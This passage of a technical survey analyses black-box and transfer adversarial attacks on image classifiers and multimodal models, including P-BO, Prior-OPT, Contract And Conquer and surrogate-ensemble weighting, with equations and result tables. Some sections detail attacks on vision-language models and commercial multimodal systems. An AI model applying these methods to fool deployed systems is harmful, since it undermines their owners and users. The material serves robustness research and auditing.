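The last two rows cover a variant that leaves the random directions unbiased and averages the finished RGF estimate with the surrogate's gradient. The best weights are roughly proportional to the two cosines. Averaging uses the information slightly better than biased sampling does. For a surrogate cosine of 0.01 and 50 random directions, the formulas give it a combined cosine of 0.017, compared with 0.015 for biased sampling.

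Fitting accounts for a much larger share of the reduction in queries than retraining did in LeBA or MCG. Even compared with equal-weight averaging, the best fixed coefficient in the table, fitting contributes 39 to 56% of the total reduction. Under the maximum norm on Inception-V3, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 94.4% to 85.4% without reducing queries, whereas the fitted version succeeded on 93.8% of images and cut the average from 1,565 queries to 979.

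Part of this advantage comes from choosing when to query. The fixed versions query 50 random directions at every step, while the fitted version skips them whenever the surrogate looks good enough. A simple schedule that followed the surrogate for the first few steps and then switched to random directions might achieve much of the same saving, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

The surrogate also helped less when the random directions were more efficient. Useful perturbations tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels, so the directions were restricted to coarse patterns with 7,500 values instead of 268,203. This lowered the average number of queries on Inception-V3 to 910 for RGF and 649 for P-RGF. The surrogate now reduced queries by 29%, down from 43%, as one would expect if each random query yields a larger cosine than before.

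Fitting a coefficient doesn't make up for limited use of the surrogate. With the same images, budget and surrogate, Yang and colleagues' SimBA++ attack needed 295.7 queries on Inception-V3 without fitting anything. SimBA++ runs a full transfer attack at intervals, while P-RGF uses the surrogate only for one gradient at a time.

### The surrogate's loss as a prediction

A gradient describes the surrogate only near the current image. P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), an attack Cheng, Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the surrogate's loss to predict the target's loss anywhere within the perturbation budget.

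Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of an unknown function from the values measured so far, then uses it to choose the next point to measure. The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives every point a predicted value and an uncertainty. Its *kernel* $k$ sets how similar the function's values should be at two points, based on the distance between those points.

Let $J_T(\delta)$ be the negative of the target's attack loss for the perturbation $\delta$, so that higher values are better for the attacker, and let $J_S(\delta)$ be the same quantity on the surrogate. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation predicts zero everywhere until the first answers arrive. P-BO starts from $\lambda J_S$ instead, and after some queries predicts

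$$\mu(\delta)=\lambda J_S(\delta)+k(\delta)^\top K^{-1}(y-\lambda s).$$

Here $y$ contains the target's values at the queried perturbations, and $s$ contains the surrogate's values at the same perturbations. The matrix $K$ contains the kernel's similarities between the queried perturbations, and the vector $k(\delta)$ contains the similarities between each of them and $\delta$. The second term corrects the surrogate using its past errors. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the surrogate predicted 2.0 at the only perturbation queried so far, where the target returned 1.4. The model lowers its prediction by 0.6 at that perturbation and by 0.3 at one whose similarity to it is one half. At distant perturbations, its prediction stays close to the surrogate's.

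The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends ten random perturbations to the target.
2. The attacker fits $\lambda$ and the kernel's settings to all the answers so far.
3. The attacker uses PGD to find the perturbation with the highest $\mu(\delta)+3\sigma(\delta)$, where $\sigma(\delta)$ is the model's uncertainty. This favours perturbations that look promising or that lie far from earlier queries.
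4. The attacker sends that perturbation to the target, adds the answer to the data and returns to step 2.

Fitting $\lambda$ takes no queries of its own. The attacker first rescales $y$ and $s$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the value that makes the answers most likely under the model. For a given kernel this is a weighted regression of the target's values on the surrogate's:

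$$\lambda^*=\frac{s^\top K^{-1}y}{s^\top K^{-1}s}.$$

If the queried perturbations were all too far apart to inform one another, $\lambda^*$ would be the ordinary correlation between the two models' values.

### The regret bound

*Regret* is the total shortfall over $N$ queries between the best achievable value and the values the attacker got. For $\lambda=1$, Cheng and colleagues prove that

$$R_N\le\|J_T-J_S\|_k\,\sqrt{\frac{8N\gamma_N}{\log(1+\tau^{-2})}}.$$

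The norm $\|\cdot\|_k$ is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel implies. The term $\gamma_N$ measures how much $N$ queries can reveal about the function, and $\tau^2$ is the noise the model assumes in the answers. Without a surrogate, the same bound holds with $\|J_T\|_k$ in place of $\|J_T-J_S\|_k$, so the surrogate improves the bound only if subtracting its loss reduces the norm.

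This is a demanding condition. For two linear functions of equal steepness, it requires a cosine above 0.5 between their gradients, and in high dimensions random pairs almost never come close to that. The coefficient removes the problem in theory, because the best $\lambda$ changes the squared norm to

$$\|J_T-\lambda^*J_S\|_k^2=\|J_T\|_k^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two functions in this norm. The result can't be larger than $\|J_T\|_k^2$. But at $\rho=0.05$ the bound improves by only about 0.1%. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to fit the coefficient and little reason to expect much from a weakly related surrogate. It also limits only the worst case, and the attacker has to estimate $\lambda^*$ from a handful of answers.

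### Where fitting the coefficient mattered

Cheng and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate to versions with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and with $\lambda$ fitted. The attacks in the table were untargeted and had a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The surrogates were a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per success, including the ten random queries.

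| Target | No surrogate | $\lambda=1$ | Fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 83 | 99.9%, 16 | 100%, 15 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 99.7%, 93 | 99.7%, 25 | 100%, 19 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 99.7%, 81 | 99.9%, 14 | 100%, 14 |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 89.2%, 169 | 60.8%, 186 | 91.4%, 115 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 97.8%, 133 | 78.7%, 136 | 98.7%, 95 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 77.5%, 219 | 43.9%, 223 | 83.6%, 189 |

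On CIFAR-10, fixing $\lambda$ at 1 already gave at least 92% of the saving. The median was 11 queries on all three targets, so the attack succeeded on at least half of the images by the first query after the ten random ones. That query is close to an ordinary transfer attack.

On ImageNet, trusting the surrogate fully ($\lambda = 1$) was much worse than using no surrogate, but fitting $\lambda$ took 18 to 30% fewer queries than using no surrogate, if each failure counts as 1,000 queries. After five iterations, the fitted $\lambda$ averaged about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and it was lowest for ViT-B/16, the only vision transformer among the targets. The experiments don't include a control that uses a constant $\lambda$ of 0.4 for every ImageNet image, so they show that 1 is a bad constant but not how much the attacker gains by fitting each image separately.

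Fitting helped more in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On DenseNet-121, it raised the success rate from 91.2% to 97.1% and cut the average number of queries from 97 to 55. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the WideResNet surrogate with an adversarially trained model, the average for untargeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 rose from 15 queries to 66 even with a fitted coefficient, but this was still below the 83 needed without a surrogate.

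As with P-RGF, the surrogate helped less when the search was restricted to coarser perturbations. Under this restriction, Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate averaged 104, 102 and 170 queries on the three ImageNet targets, while P-BO averaged 81, 94 and 148. Their success rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. An attack that used only the surrogate's loss, with no correction from the target's outputs, succeeded on 26 to 65% of images, so most of the attack's reliability came from the queries.

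They also attacked three vision-language models from 2023, which describe images in words. For each of 120 images, they chose the word for the main object and counted the attack as a success if the caption no longer contained that word or a close equivalent. The surrogate was MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

| Target | No surrogate | $\lambda=1$ | Fitted $\lambda$ |
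|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.3%, 96 | 95.8%, 16 | 95.8%, 13 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.2%, 58 | 83.3%, 24 | 90.8%, 27 |
| VPGTrans | 45.8%, 84 | 91.7%, 21 | 96.7%, 24 |

The surrogate itself accounted for most of the difference on InstructBLIP and VPGTrans. On mPLUG-Owl, fitting the coefficient added more than the surrogate did at $\lambda=1$, but only by nine images.

### Weighting several gradients

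The same approach extends to several surrogates. The attacker measures the slope of the target's loss along each surrogate's gradient and uses these slopes as the weights. If $p_1,\dots,p_s$ are the surrogates' gradients after the attacker has made them orthogonal and scaled them to length 1, the best combination is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}(p_i^\top g_T)\,p_i .$$

This is the *projection* of the target's gradient onto the span of the surrogates' gradients, and no other combination has a higher cosine with $g_T$. Unlike ensemble weights inside a loss, these weights can be negative. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the target gradient is $(0.96,-0.28)$, non-negative weights reach a cosine of at most 0.96, while the projection reaches 1.

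If the $p_i$ have cosines $\alpha_i$ with the target's gradient, the projection has a cosine of $\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_i^2}$. With twenty orthogonal surrogates that each have a cosine of 0.05, the projection would reach 0.22. Equal weights would also reach 0.22, because fitting helps only when the surrogates' cosines differ. If one surrogate had a cosine of 0.10 and the other nineteen 0.01, equal weights would give 0.065 and the projection 0.109.

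When the target model returns scores, measuring each slope takes one query, but when it returns only the top class, measuring a slope takes many more. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) proved that P-RGF-type methods converge, and they also introduced and analyzed a faster version.

### Ray search with only the top class

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the projection to hard-label targets. Ray search picks a direction $\theta$ from the clean image and finds the distance $r(\theta)$ at which the target's predicted class changes. The attacker then adjusts $\theta$ to shorten that distance. Although the target returns only classes, $r(\theta)$ usually varies smoothly, so the attacker can estimate its gradient.

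Measuring $r(\theta)$ takes a binary search with several queries. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these searches by turning the ray slightly towards a random direction $u$ and sending the target the image at the old distance along the new ray. If the target still returns the true class, the boundary is farther away along the new ray; otherwise it is no farther. One query thus gives the sign of the slope along $u$, but not its size. Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its sign and adds up the results.

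A surrogate has its own boundary distance $r_S(\theta)$, and Ma and colleagues obtain its gradient without querying the target. Let $m_S(\theta,\rho)$ be the surrogate's score for the true class minus its best other score at distance $\rho$ along the ray. This margin is zero at the boundary, so differentiating $m_S(\theta,r_S(\theta))=0$ gives

$$\nabla r_S(\theta)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta m_S}{\partial m_S/\partial\rho}\quad\text{at }\rho=r_S(\theta).$$

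The denominator is a negative scalar because the margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so it cancels the minus sign. The surrogate's margin gradient at its own boundary therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of $r_S$.

Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT then make $s$ surrogate gradients and $q-s$ random vectors orthogonal to one another, but combine them differently. Prior-Sign-OPT uses one query per direction to find only the sign of the slope. Prior-OPT first uses signs to merge the random directions into one vector, then uses binary searches to measure the slopes along that vector and each surrogate gradient. It needs somewhat more queries per step, but it can give a good surrogate more weight than a poor one.

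Let $P$ be the sum of the surrogates' squared cosines $\alpha_i^2$, now measured against the true gradient of $r$, and let $\gamma$ be the cosine between Prior-OPT's estimate and that gradient. In $d$ dimensions, Ma and colleagues' result amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]=P+(1-P)\,\frac{1+2(q-s-1)/\pi}{d-s}.$$

The first term comes from the surrogates and the second from the random directions. The factor $2/\pi$ comes from using signs instead of exact slopes, which reduces the squared cosine to about 64% of what exact slopes would give. The table shows approximate expected cosines for one surrogate, 200 directions and a CIFAR-10 image.

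| Surrogate cosine | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Prior-Sign-OPT can't benefit much from a good surrogate, because it gives that surrogate the same weight as each of the 199 random directions. With a surrogate cosine of 0.9, it does worse than random directions alone.

For a 224 by 224 image and one surrogate, Prior-OPT's expected squared cosine exceeds Sign-OPT's once the surrogate's cosine passes about 0.002. This comparison uses the same number of directions for both methods, not the same number of queries, and assumes that $r$ is nearly linear over the small turns. A higher expected squared cosine also doesn't guarantee a shorter final distance.

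### What extra surrogates added

The table covers Ma and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the average Euclidean distance to the clean image after 2,000 queries, then after 10,000, and lower is better. They counted an attack as successful if its distance was below about 12.3.

| Surrogates in Prior-OPT | ResNet-101 | Swin Transformer | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
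| None (Sign-OPT) | 21.2, 4.8 | 53.4, 9.9 | 35.8, 7.2 |
| 1 | 7.1, 2.2 | 39.4, 9.6 | 29.1, 5.9 |
| 2 | 6.5, 2.0 | 18.0, 4.9 | 16.2, 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4, 1.7 | 13.9, 3.7 | 13.0, 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.2, 1.6 | 12.7, 2.9 | 11.0, 2.2 |
| 5 | 5.4, 1.6 | 12.1, 2.6 | 10.4, 2.2 |

The first surrogate gave most of the improvement on ResNet-101, but the second mattered more on the two transformers. The surrogates for the transformer targets were a ResNet-50, then ConViT and three other transformer-based models. If Ma and colleagues added them in the order listed, the large drop at two surrogates comes from adding the first transformer-based model, not simply from having a second gradient. Later surrogates still helped on the transformers, but ResNet-101 showed no gain after the fourth.

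A poor surrogate could leave the attacker worse off. On a standard vision transformer, Prior-OPT with only a ResNet-50 surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries but behind after 10,000, with an average distance of 5.2 compared with 4.6. A likely reason is that Prior-OPT's extra binary searches continue to use queries even when the surrogate's gradient no longer helps much. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate reduced Prior-OPT's average distance to 3.6.

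Using a surrogate to choose the initial direction also helped mainly early in the attack. On Inception-V4, starting from a PGD example reduced Prior-OPT's distance after 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2, but after 10,000 queries the distance was slightly larger with the PGD start (4.5) than without it (4.0).

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did better than Prior-Sign-OPT with fewer than 5,000 queries and worse later on. After 20,000 queries on the vision transformer, with both surrogates, Prior-OPT's average distance was 12.7 and Prior-Sign-OPT's was 7.5. Sign-OPT reached 8.3 with no surrogate. The theory doesn't predict this reversal. Given the same directions and exact slopes, Prior-OPT's estimate is always at least as accurate, because Prior-Sign-OPT's estimate is one of the combinations Prior-OPT chooses from. The cause must be the number of queries the binary searches use, errors in the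 slopes they measure, or some later part of the attack, such as the choice of step size.

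## Distilling the target around one image

*Contract And Conquer* (2026), by Anna Chistyakova and Mikhail Pautov, offers a guarantee that repeatedly retraining the surrogate will eventually produce an image that fools the target. None of the surrogate-retraining attacks described so far has such a guarantee, and P-BO's regret bound applies to a surrogate that never changes. The attacker *distils* the target by training a smaller network on its outputs, then attacks that network close to one image and adds each failed attempt to the training data. This surrogate only has to match the target around the image under attack, whereas substitute training tried to copy the target across the whole input space.

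### A region that moves and shrinks

The attack is untargeted and works with either scores or top-class labels. Let $U_r(a)$ be the set of images whose pixel values all lie within $r$ of those in image $a$. The search begins in $U_\delta(x)$, where $x$ is the clean image, and runs as follows:

1. The attacker labels a starting set of ordinary images by querying the target, and adds $x$ with its class $y$.
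2. The attacker trains the surrogate, a ResNet-18, on the whole set.
3. The attacker runs three steps of a momentum version of PGD on the surrogate, inside the current region, to make an image $z_j$ that the surrogate misclassifies.
4. The attacker sends $z_j$ to the target. If the target returns the same wrong class as the surrogate, the attack ends.
5. Otherwise the attacker adds $z_j$ and the target's answer to the training set, moves the region and returns to step 2, unless the queries have run out.

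With $z_0=x$, the new region is

$$U_j=U_\delta(x)\cap U_{\rho_j}(z_j),\qquad \rho_j=t\,\|z_j-z_{j-1}\|_\infty,\qquad 0<t<1.$$

Each region is centred on the latest failed attempt, and its radius is $t$ times the distance between the last two attempts. Chistyakova and Pautov set $t$ to 0.99, so the distance between successive attempts must shrink by at least 1% each round.

Suppose $\delta=0.25$, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first attempt raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.75. The second attempt must keep that pixel between 0.5025 and 0.75, so it can't return the pixel to its original value or make it darker than that. Later attempts can, because the regions needn't lie inside one another.

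Step 4 is stricter than an untargeted attacker needs. If the surrogate classifies an image of a dog as a cat and the target classifies it as a fox, the loop continues even though the target's label is already wrong.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem in *Contract And Conquer* makes three main assumptions:

- In every round, the attack on the surrogate succeeds.
- The surrogate's outputs change at a limited rate. If no pixel moves by more than $r$, no class probability changes by more than $\gamma r$, with the same $\gamma$ in every round.
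- After each refit, the surrogate gives every collected image the target's class, with a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ over the next class.

The attack then yields an adversarial example for the target by round $n-1$, where $n$ is any number that satisfies

$$t^{\,n-1}\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n-1\ge\frac{\ln(\gamma\delta/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/t)}.$$

The proof compares two successive attempts, $z_{n-1}$ and $z_n$. The first attempt lies within $\delta$ of $x$, and each later move is at most $t$ times as long as the one before, so $z_n$ lies within $t^{n-1}\delta$ of $z_{n-1}$. Once that distance falls below $\varepsilon/\gamma$, no class probability can differ by $\varepsilon$ between the two images. The surrogate's top class at $z_{n-1}$ led by more than $2\varepsilon$, so it is still the top class at $z_n$. But $z_n$ fools the surrogate, so that class must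 be wrong. Since the surrogate has learned the target's answer at $z_{n-1}$, the target must have misclassified $z_{n-1}$ too.

So the argument proves only that the target misclassified the *previous* image, although the theorem's wording suggests that the latest one transfers. This hardly matters for an untargeted attacker, who needs just one misclassified image.

The number of rounds depends mostly on $t$. If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.25 and $\gamma$ is 32, the bound is 345 rounds, and every tenfold increase in $\gamma$ adds 229. A $\gamma$ of 32 means that moving every pixel by four levels out of 255 can change a class probability by about 0.5. Chistyakova and Pautov report no measurements of $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$ for the networks they attacked, so the bound for those networks is unknown.

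### What happens if the target is robust

The theorem doesn't imply that every target is vulnerable. If a target correctly returns $y$ everywhere in $U_\delta(x)$, every failed attempt enters the training set with the label $y$. By the proof's reasoning, the surrogate must eventually return $y$ throughout the shrunken region, and an attack on the surrogate must fail. The three assumptions therefore can't all hold for such a target, whatever surrogate the attacker chooses.

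Chistyakova and Pautov write that a suitable architecture and training can satisfy both assumptions at once, the one about fit and the one about attacking the surrogate, and that both can be verified in practice. An attacker can check them after each round but can't know in advance that they will keep holding. If the attack on the surrogate fails in round 200, the guarantee no longer holds. That failure doesn't prove that the target is robust, since an adversarial example may lie in a part of the original region that the search has left.

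Exact fit is probably the easier condition to meet. A ResNet-18 can memorise the training set, because it has millions of parameters and the set has only hundreds of images, but fitting every image by a large margin may take longer training. The condition could fail if the target gives different answers to the same image.

In slides from May 2026, Pautov (2026), also under the title *Contract And Conquer*, presents a revised theorem that states the hidden assumption openly: adversarial examples must exist in the shrunken regions for both the surrogate and the target. It also relaxes the demand for exact fit. The surrogate $S_j$ need only match the target $T$ to within $E/2$ at one sufficiently late attempt, but must misclassify its own adversarial example by a margin of at least $2E$. The number of rounds is then at most $\tilde k+1$, with

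$$\tilde k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(E(1-t)/(2\gamma\delta)\big)}{\ln t}\right\rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ now limits how fast the *difference* $S_j-T$ can change. The factor $1-t$ appears because the well-fitted attempt may be many rounds old, so the proof has to add up all the moves since then.

This version does address transfer of the latest image, but its bound is looser. With $E=0.25$ and the other values as before, the bound is 874 rounds, well above the 500 queries that the ImageNet experiments allowed. This version also suits score-based targets better than hard-label ones, because a hard-label target's output jumps at a class boundary, so $S_j-T$ has no bounded rate of change there.

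### An earlier attack without the shrinking region

Shrinking the region makes the guarantee quantitative. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar loop in a fixed region. Its proof relies on the fact that an infinite sequence of points in a bounded region must contain points arbitrarily close together. Eventually, the surrogate's new adversarial example falls so close to an old one, where the surrogate already matches the target's scores, that the two models must agree on the new example too. This shows that the attack succeeds after finitely many rounds, but gives no limit on how many. It too assumes that the attack on the surrogate always succeeds.

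Their experiments give more evidence on whether the surrogate has to be a good copy. The targets were ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the attack could change each pixel by up to about 13 levels. The table covers three surrogates against the CIFAR-10 target.

| Surrogate | Starting images | New images per round | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 600 | 400 | 4,160 |
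| ResNet-18 | 600 | 200 | 530 |
| Small network, three convolutional layers | 10 | 10 | 32.8 |

The smallest surrogate needed by far the fewest queries. No network can learn CIFAR-10 from a few dozen images, so a surrogate evidently doesn't need to match the target globally to produce examples that fool it. But the comparison changes the batch sizes along with the architecture, and the small network never succeeded with only five starting images and five per round. The ResNet-18's average query count is also lower than the number of images in its starting set, so these counts can't include all the queries used to label that set.

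Fitting the target's answers around the image seems to have added little after the first ten training queries, so the results by round don't support crediting the small network's success to a good local fit. Lukyanov and colleagues fixed the total at 200 queries and varied how many had gone into training before they measured success. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was 66% after 10 training queries, 68% after 100 and 67% after 150. On CIFAR-100 it was 84%, 85% and 86%. The rate rose slightly in the last two measurements for each dataset, to 72–74% on CIFAR-10 and 88–90% on CIFAR-100, but those measurements cover only the 10 or 20 queries that remained.

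Perhaps the small network's perturbations disrupt many classifiers regardless of the labels it was trained on. The targets were also easy to fool, since their accuracy was only 82% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. Repeating the attack with the same network trained on random labels would show how much the targets' answers matter.

*Knowledge Distillation in Local-Region for Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Lukianov, Perminov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, extended the experiments to hard labels. With the small surrogate, 92.3% of attempts succeeded on CIFAR-10, using 69.2 queries on average, and 95.4% succeeded on CIFAR-100, using 48.1 queries. With scores, the averages were 32.8 and 24 queries, the same as in 2024, although the follow-up reports different accuracies for the targets, 92% and 75%. Either at least one description of the targets is wrong, or the later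 study reused the earlier counts.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Chistyakova and Pautov attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified images per test. The limit was 500 queries, or 300 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Their attack succeeded on every image in all eight tests, four with hard labels and four with scores. For the hard-label tests, the table gives the largest pixel change in each image, averaged over the images and converted to levels out of 255. GeoDA, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use no surrogate.

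| Target | Contract And Conquer | GeoDA | HopSkipJump, maximum norm | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 39 | 46 | 92 | 141 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 42 | 48 | 144 | 181 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 18 | 18 | 74 | 109 |

These changes are large compared with those in earlier sections, where attacks on photographs were mostly limited to between 4 and 16 levels. The two ImageNet averages even exceed the paper's stated search radius of 0.125, or 32 levels. Pautov's slides give the radius as 0.25, or about 64 levels, which would resolve the conflict.

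The lead over GeoDA is small for 100 images whose results vary this much. The larger leads are over attacks that start with a big perturbation and shrink it over thousands of queries, so a 500-query limit stops them early. Sign-OPT also minimises Euclidean distance rather than the largest pixel change. On ViT-B, two attacks designed for transformers found perturbations with a smaller average Euclidean distance than Contract And Conquer, which averaged 49.3 on ImageNet with 489 queries. PAR averaged 38.8 with 322 queries and succeeded on every image, while AdvViT averaged 34.5 but succeeded on only 75% of images.

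In the score-based tests, the widest gap was on the ImageNet ViT-B, where the Square Attack succeeded on 26% of images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, it failed on 18% of images despite 300 queries and a reported perturbation of 64 levels. It needed far fewer queries in the QueryNet experiments, with a quarter of that perturbation. It may therefore have been poorly tuned here, although the targets differ.

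Contract And Conquer averaged between 488 and 490 queries in all six tests with the higher limit, and 291 in both tests with the lower one. Because these counts vary so little, they are a poor measure of how hard each target was to fool. The attack may use most of its queries on steps that every run requires, or it may continue after its first success to look for a closer example. The stated starting set has 300 images, more than the 291 queries, so the count may leave out some of the queries used to label them.

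The running time suggests that the loop went through few full refits. Pautov reports that an attack on the ImageNet ResNet-50 took 17.3 seconds, and each refit could involve up to 100 passes over hundreds of images. With $t=0.99$, the guaranteed reduction in the distance between attempts is less than 10% after ten rounds, so the mechanism behind the theorem may have contributed little to the results. Chistyakova and Pautov didn't test the attack with a surrogate frozen after its first fit, or with a region of constant size. Either control would help separate the effect of updating from that of a large perturbation budget.

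### Proving that a model is not robust

Pautov presents the attack as a tool for regulators and asks how to guarantee that a given black-box model is *not* robust. He cites the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's page on *Article 15* lists adversarial examples among the threats that such systems need measures against. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Technical standards are still being drafted. In May, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, sent out a draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment.

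An auditor who finds an adversarial example doesn't need the theorem. *Blackbox Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* notes that a single query can verify a misclassification, but that establishing whether an image is vulnerable may take many more. A guarantee would be most useful when an attack keeps failing and the auditor has to decide whether to stop. The theorem doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes the image is vulnerable, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

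*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that depends more directly on the target. The attack queries the target on random samples from a distribution of perturbed images and computes a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that a new sample will fool it.

An audit can also use more queries, because an auditor working with the owner's permission doesn't need to avoid notice. The auditor can plan for 500 queries per image, or 50,000 for a sample of 100, and can label the starting set once and reuse it for every image. It then makes sense to use the remaining queries to find a smaller perturbation, since a failure at 40 levels is weak evidence about robustness at four. If the owner will share the model's parameters, the auditor can run PGD on the target itself and doesn't need a surrogate.

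## Adaptive weights with and without the target's answers

Some attacks adapt their surrogates, or the weights on them, without querying the target, using only quantities computed on the surrogates. These attacks matter for judging BASES, which uses queries to set its ensemble weights. If weights chosen without the target's answers work as well, those queries add little.

*SEP-Attack* (2026), a paper on text models, treats learned weights as ideal but hard to obtain without querying the target. Its attacker instead draws many random sets of weights and keeps some that differ widely from one another. Other attacks do adapt their weights to some signal.

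### Changing the surrogates at every step

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which has the simplest rule. The attacker has 20 pretrained image classifiers but can run only four per step. A conventional ensemble attack uses the same four at every step, while SEA picks four at random for each of its ten steps and averages their logits with equal weights. Each model has a 20% chance of being picked at each step, so the attack uses about 18 of the 20 at least once.

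The untargeted attacks were tested on 1,000 ImageNet images and eight target models, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels out of 255. Averaged over eight base attacks, the success rate was 82.4% with four fixed surrogates and 90.9% with SEA, the reported 8.5-point gain. Running all 20 models at every step reached 95.2% but took five times as much computation. SEA's gain was largest for a plain momentum attack (72.6% to 88.4%) and only about three points for the two strongest base attacks.

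A smaller test separates the effect of the number of models used per step from the effect of the number used overall. Attacks using three fixed models fooled four defended targets 30.8% of the time. Drawing three of four models at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Including the fourth model in only some steps therefore gave almost all the benefit of including it in every step.

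Yang and colleagues also tried learning which models to select by updating each model's selection probability during the attack. With two models per step and the momentum attack, learned selection reached 83.0%, independent random draws 83.5%, and random draws that avoided repeats 85.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second base attack.

With a fixed set of four surrogates, learned weights did not consistently beat equal weights. AdaEA, the 2023 adaptive ensemble attack whose paper reported the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, adjusts each surrogate's influence according to its contribution. In the SEA experiments, it reached 73.8% with the momentum attack and 78.3% with a translation-based one, compared with 72.6% and 79.0% for equal weights. It also took 15 times as long as SEA.

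These results are relevant to BASES, which lacks a control run with randomly changed weights. But most of SEA's gain probably comes from using the 16 models that a fixed set of four leaves out. BASES already runs all 20 at every step, so random variation would help it less.

### Weights from the surrogates' own scores

The cleanest test of weights set without the target's answers keeps the surrogates the same and varies only the weighting rule. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for its attack, IAU-FOA. The attack tries to make multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in words, describe one picture as if it were another. It moves the first picture's internal features towards those of the second on five surrogate image encoders, the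 networks that turn an image into a list of numbers.

Let $A_i^{(k)}$ be the similarity between the two pictures' features on surrogate $i$ at evaluation $k$. The weights are

$$w_i^{(k)}=N\,\frac{\exp(q_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(q_j)},\qquad q_i=\frac{A_i^{(k)}}{A_i^{(k-1)}}.$$

A surrogate gains weight when its similarity score has just risen faster than the others'. If one of five scores rises by 10% and the rest don't change, that surrogate's weight ends up 8% above an equal share and the others' weights end up 2% below it.

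Four rules, each tested on 100 image pairs against the same six commercial models, gave these average success rates:

| Weighting rule | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80.0 |
| Random | 81.7 |
| Proportional to current similarity | 83.2 |
| Ratio of current to previous similarity | 85.5 |

The full rule gained 5.5 points without any answers from the targets, and random weights gained nearly a third of that. The gain from random weights amounts to ten more successes in 600 attacks, so it could easily be noise. It is also unclear what the ratio measures. Each step of the attack evaluates five copies of the image at different brightnesses, and the ratio compares consecutive evaluations, so a change in score can come from the change of copy, as Jia and colleagues note.

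Other answer-free rules push in a different direction. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built a single perturbation meant to work on any image, using up to 64 surrogate encoders. At each step the attacker runs only the few encoders with the highest

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the attack's loss on encoder $i$, $n_i$ counts how often the attacker has chosen it, and $n$ is the total of those counts. The first term favours the encoders that the perturbation fools least, and the second favours those that the attacker has rarely tried. Huang and colleagues say that this selection rule is not the main reason the attack works.

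So one rule gives more weight to surrogates on which the attack is progressing, and another gives more weight to those on which it is failing. Neither uses any information about the target, so any gain must come from fooling the ensemble more thoroughly or from varying the gradients. A weight search that uses queries can also gain in both ways.

### A second surrogate in place of the target

BMAT (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*) has the same nested structure as the query attacks but uses another model that the attacker holds in place of the target. Its "soft weights" are the surrogate network's parameters, not ensemble weights.

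Let $\ell$ be the ordinary classification loss, which an untargeted attacker wants to raise, and $\theta$ the surrogate's parameters. The inner problem is

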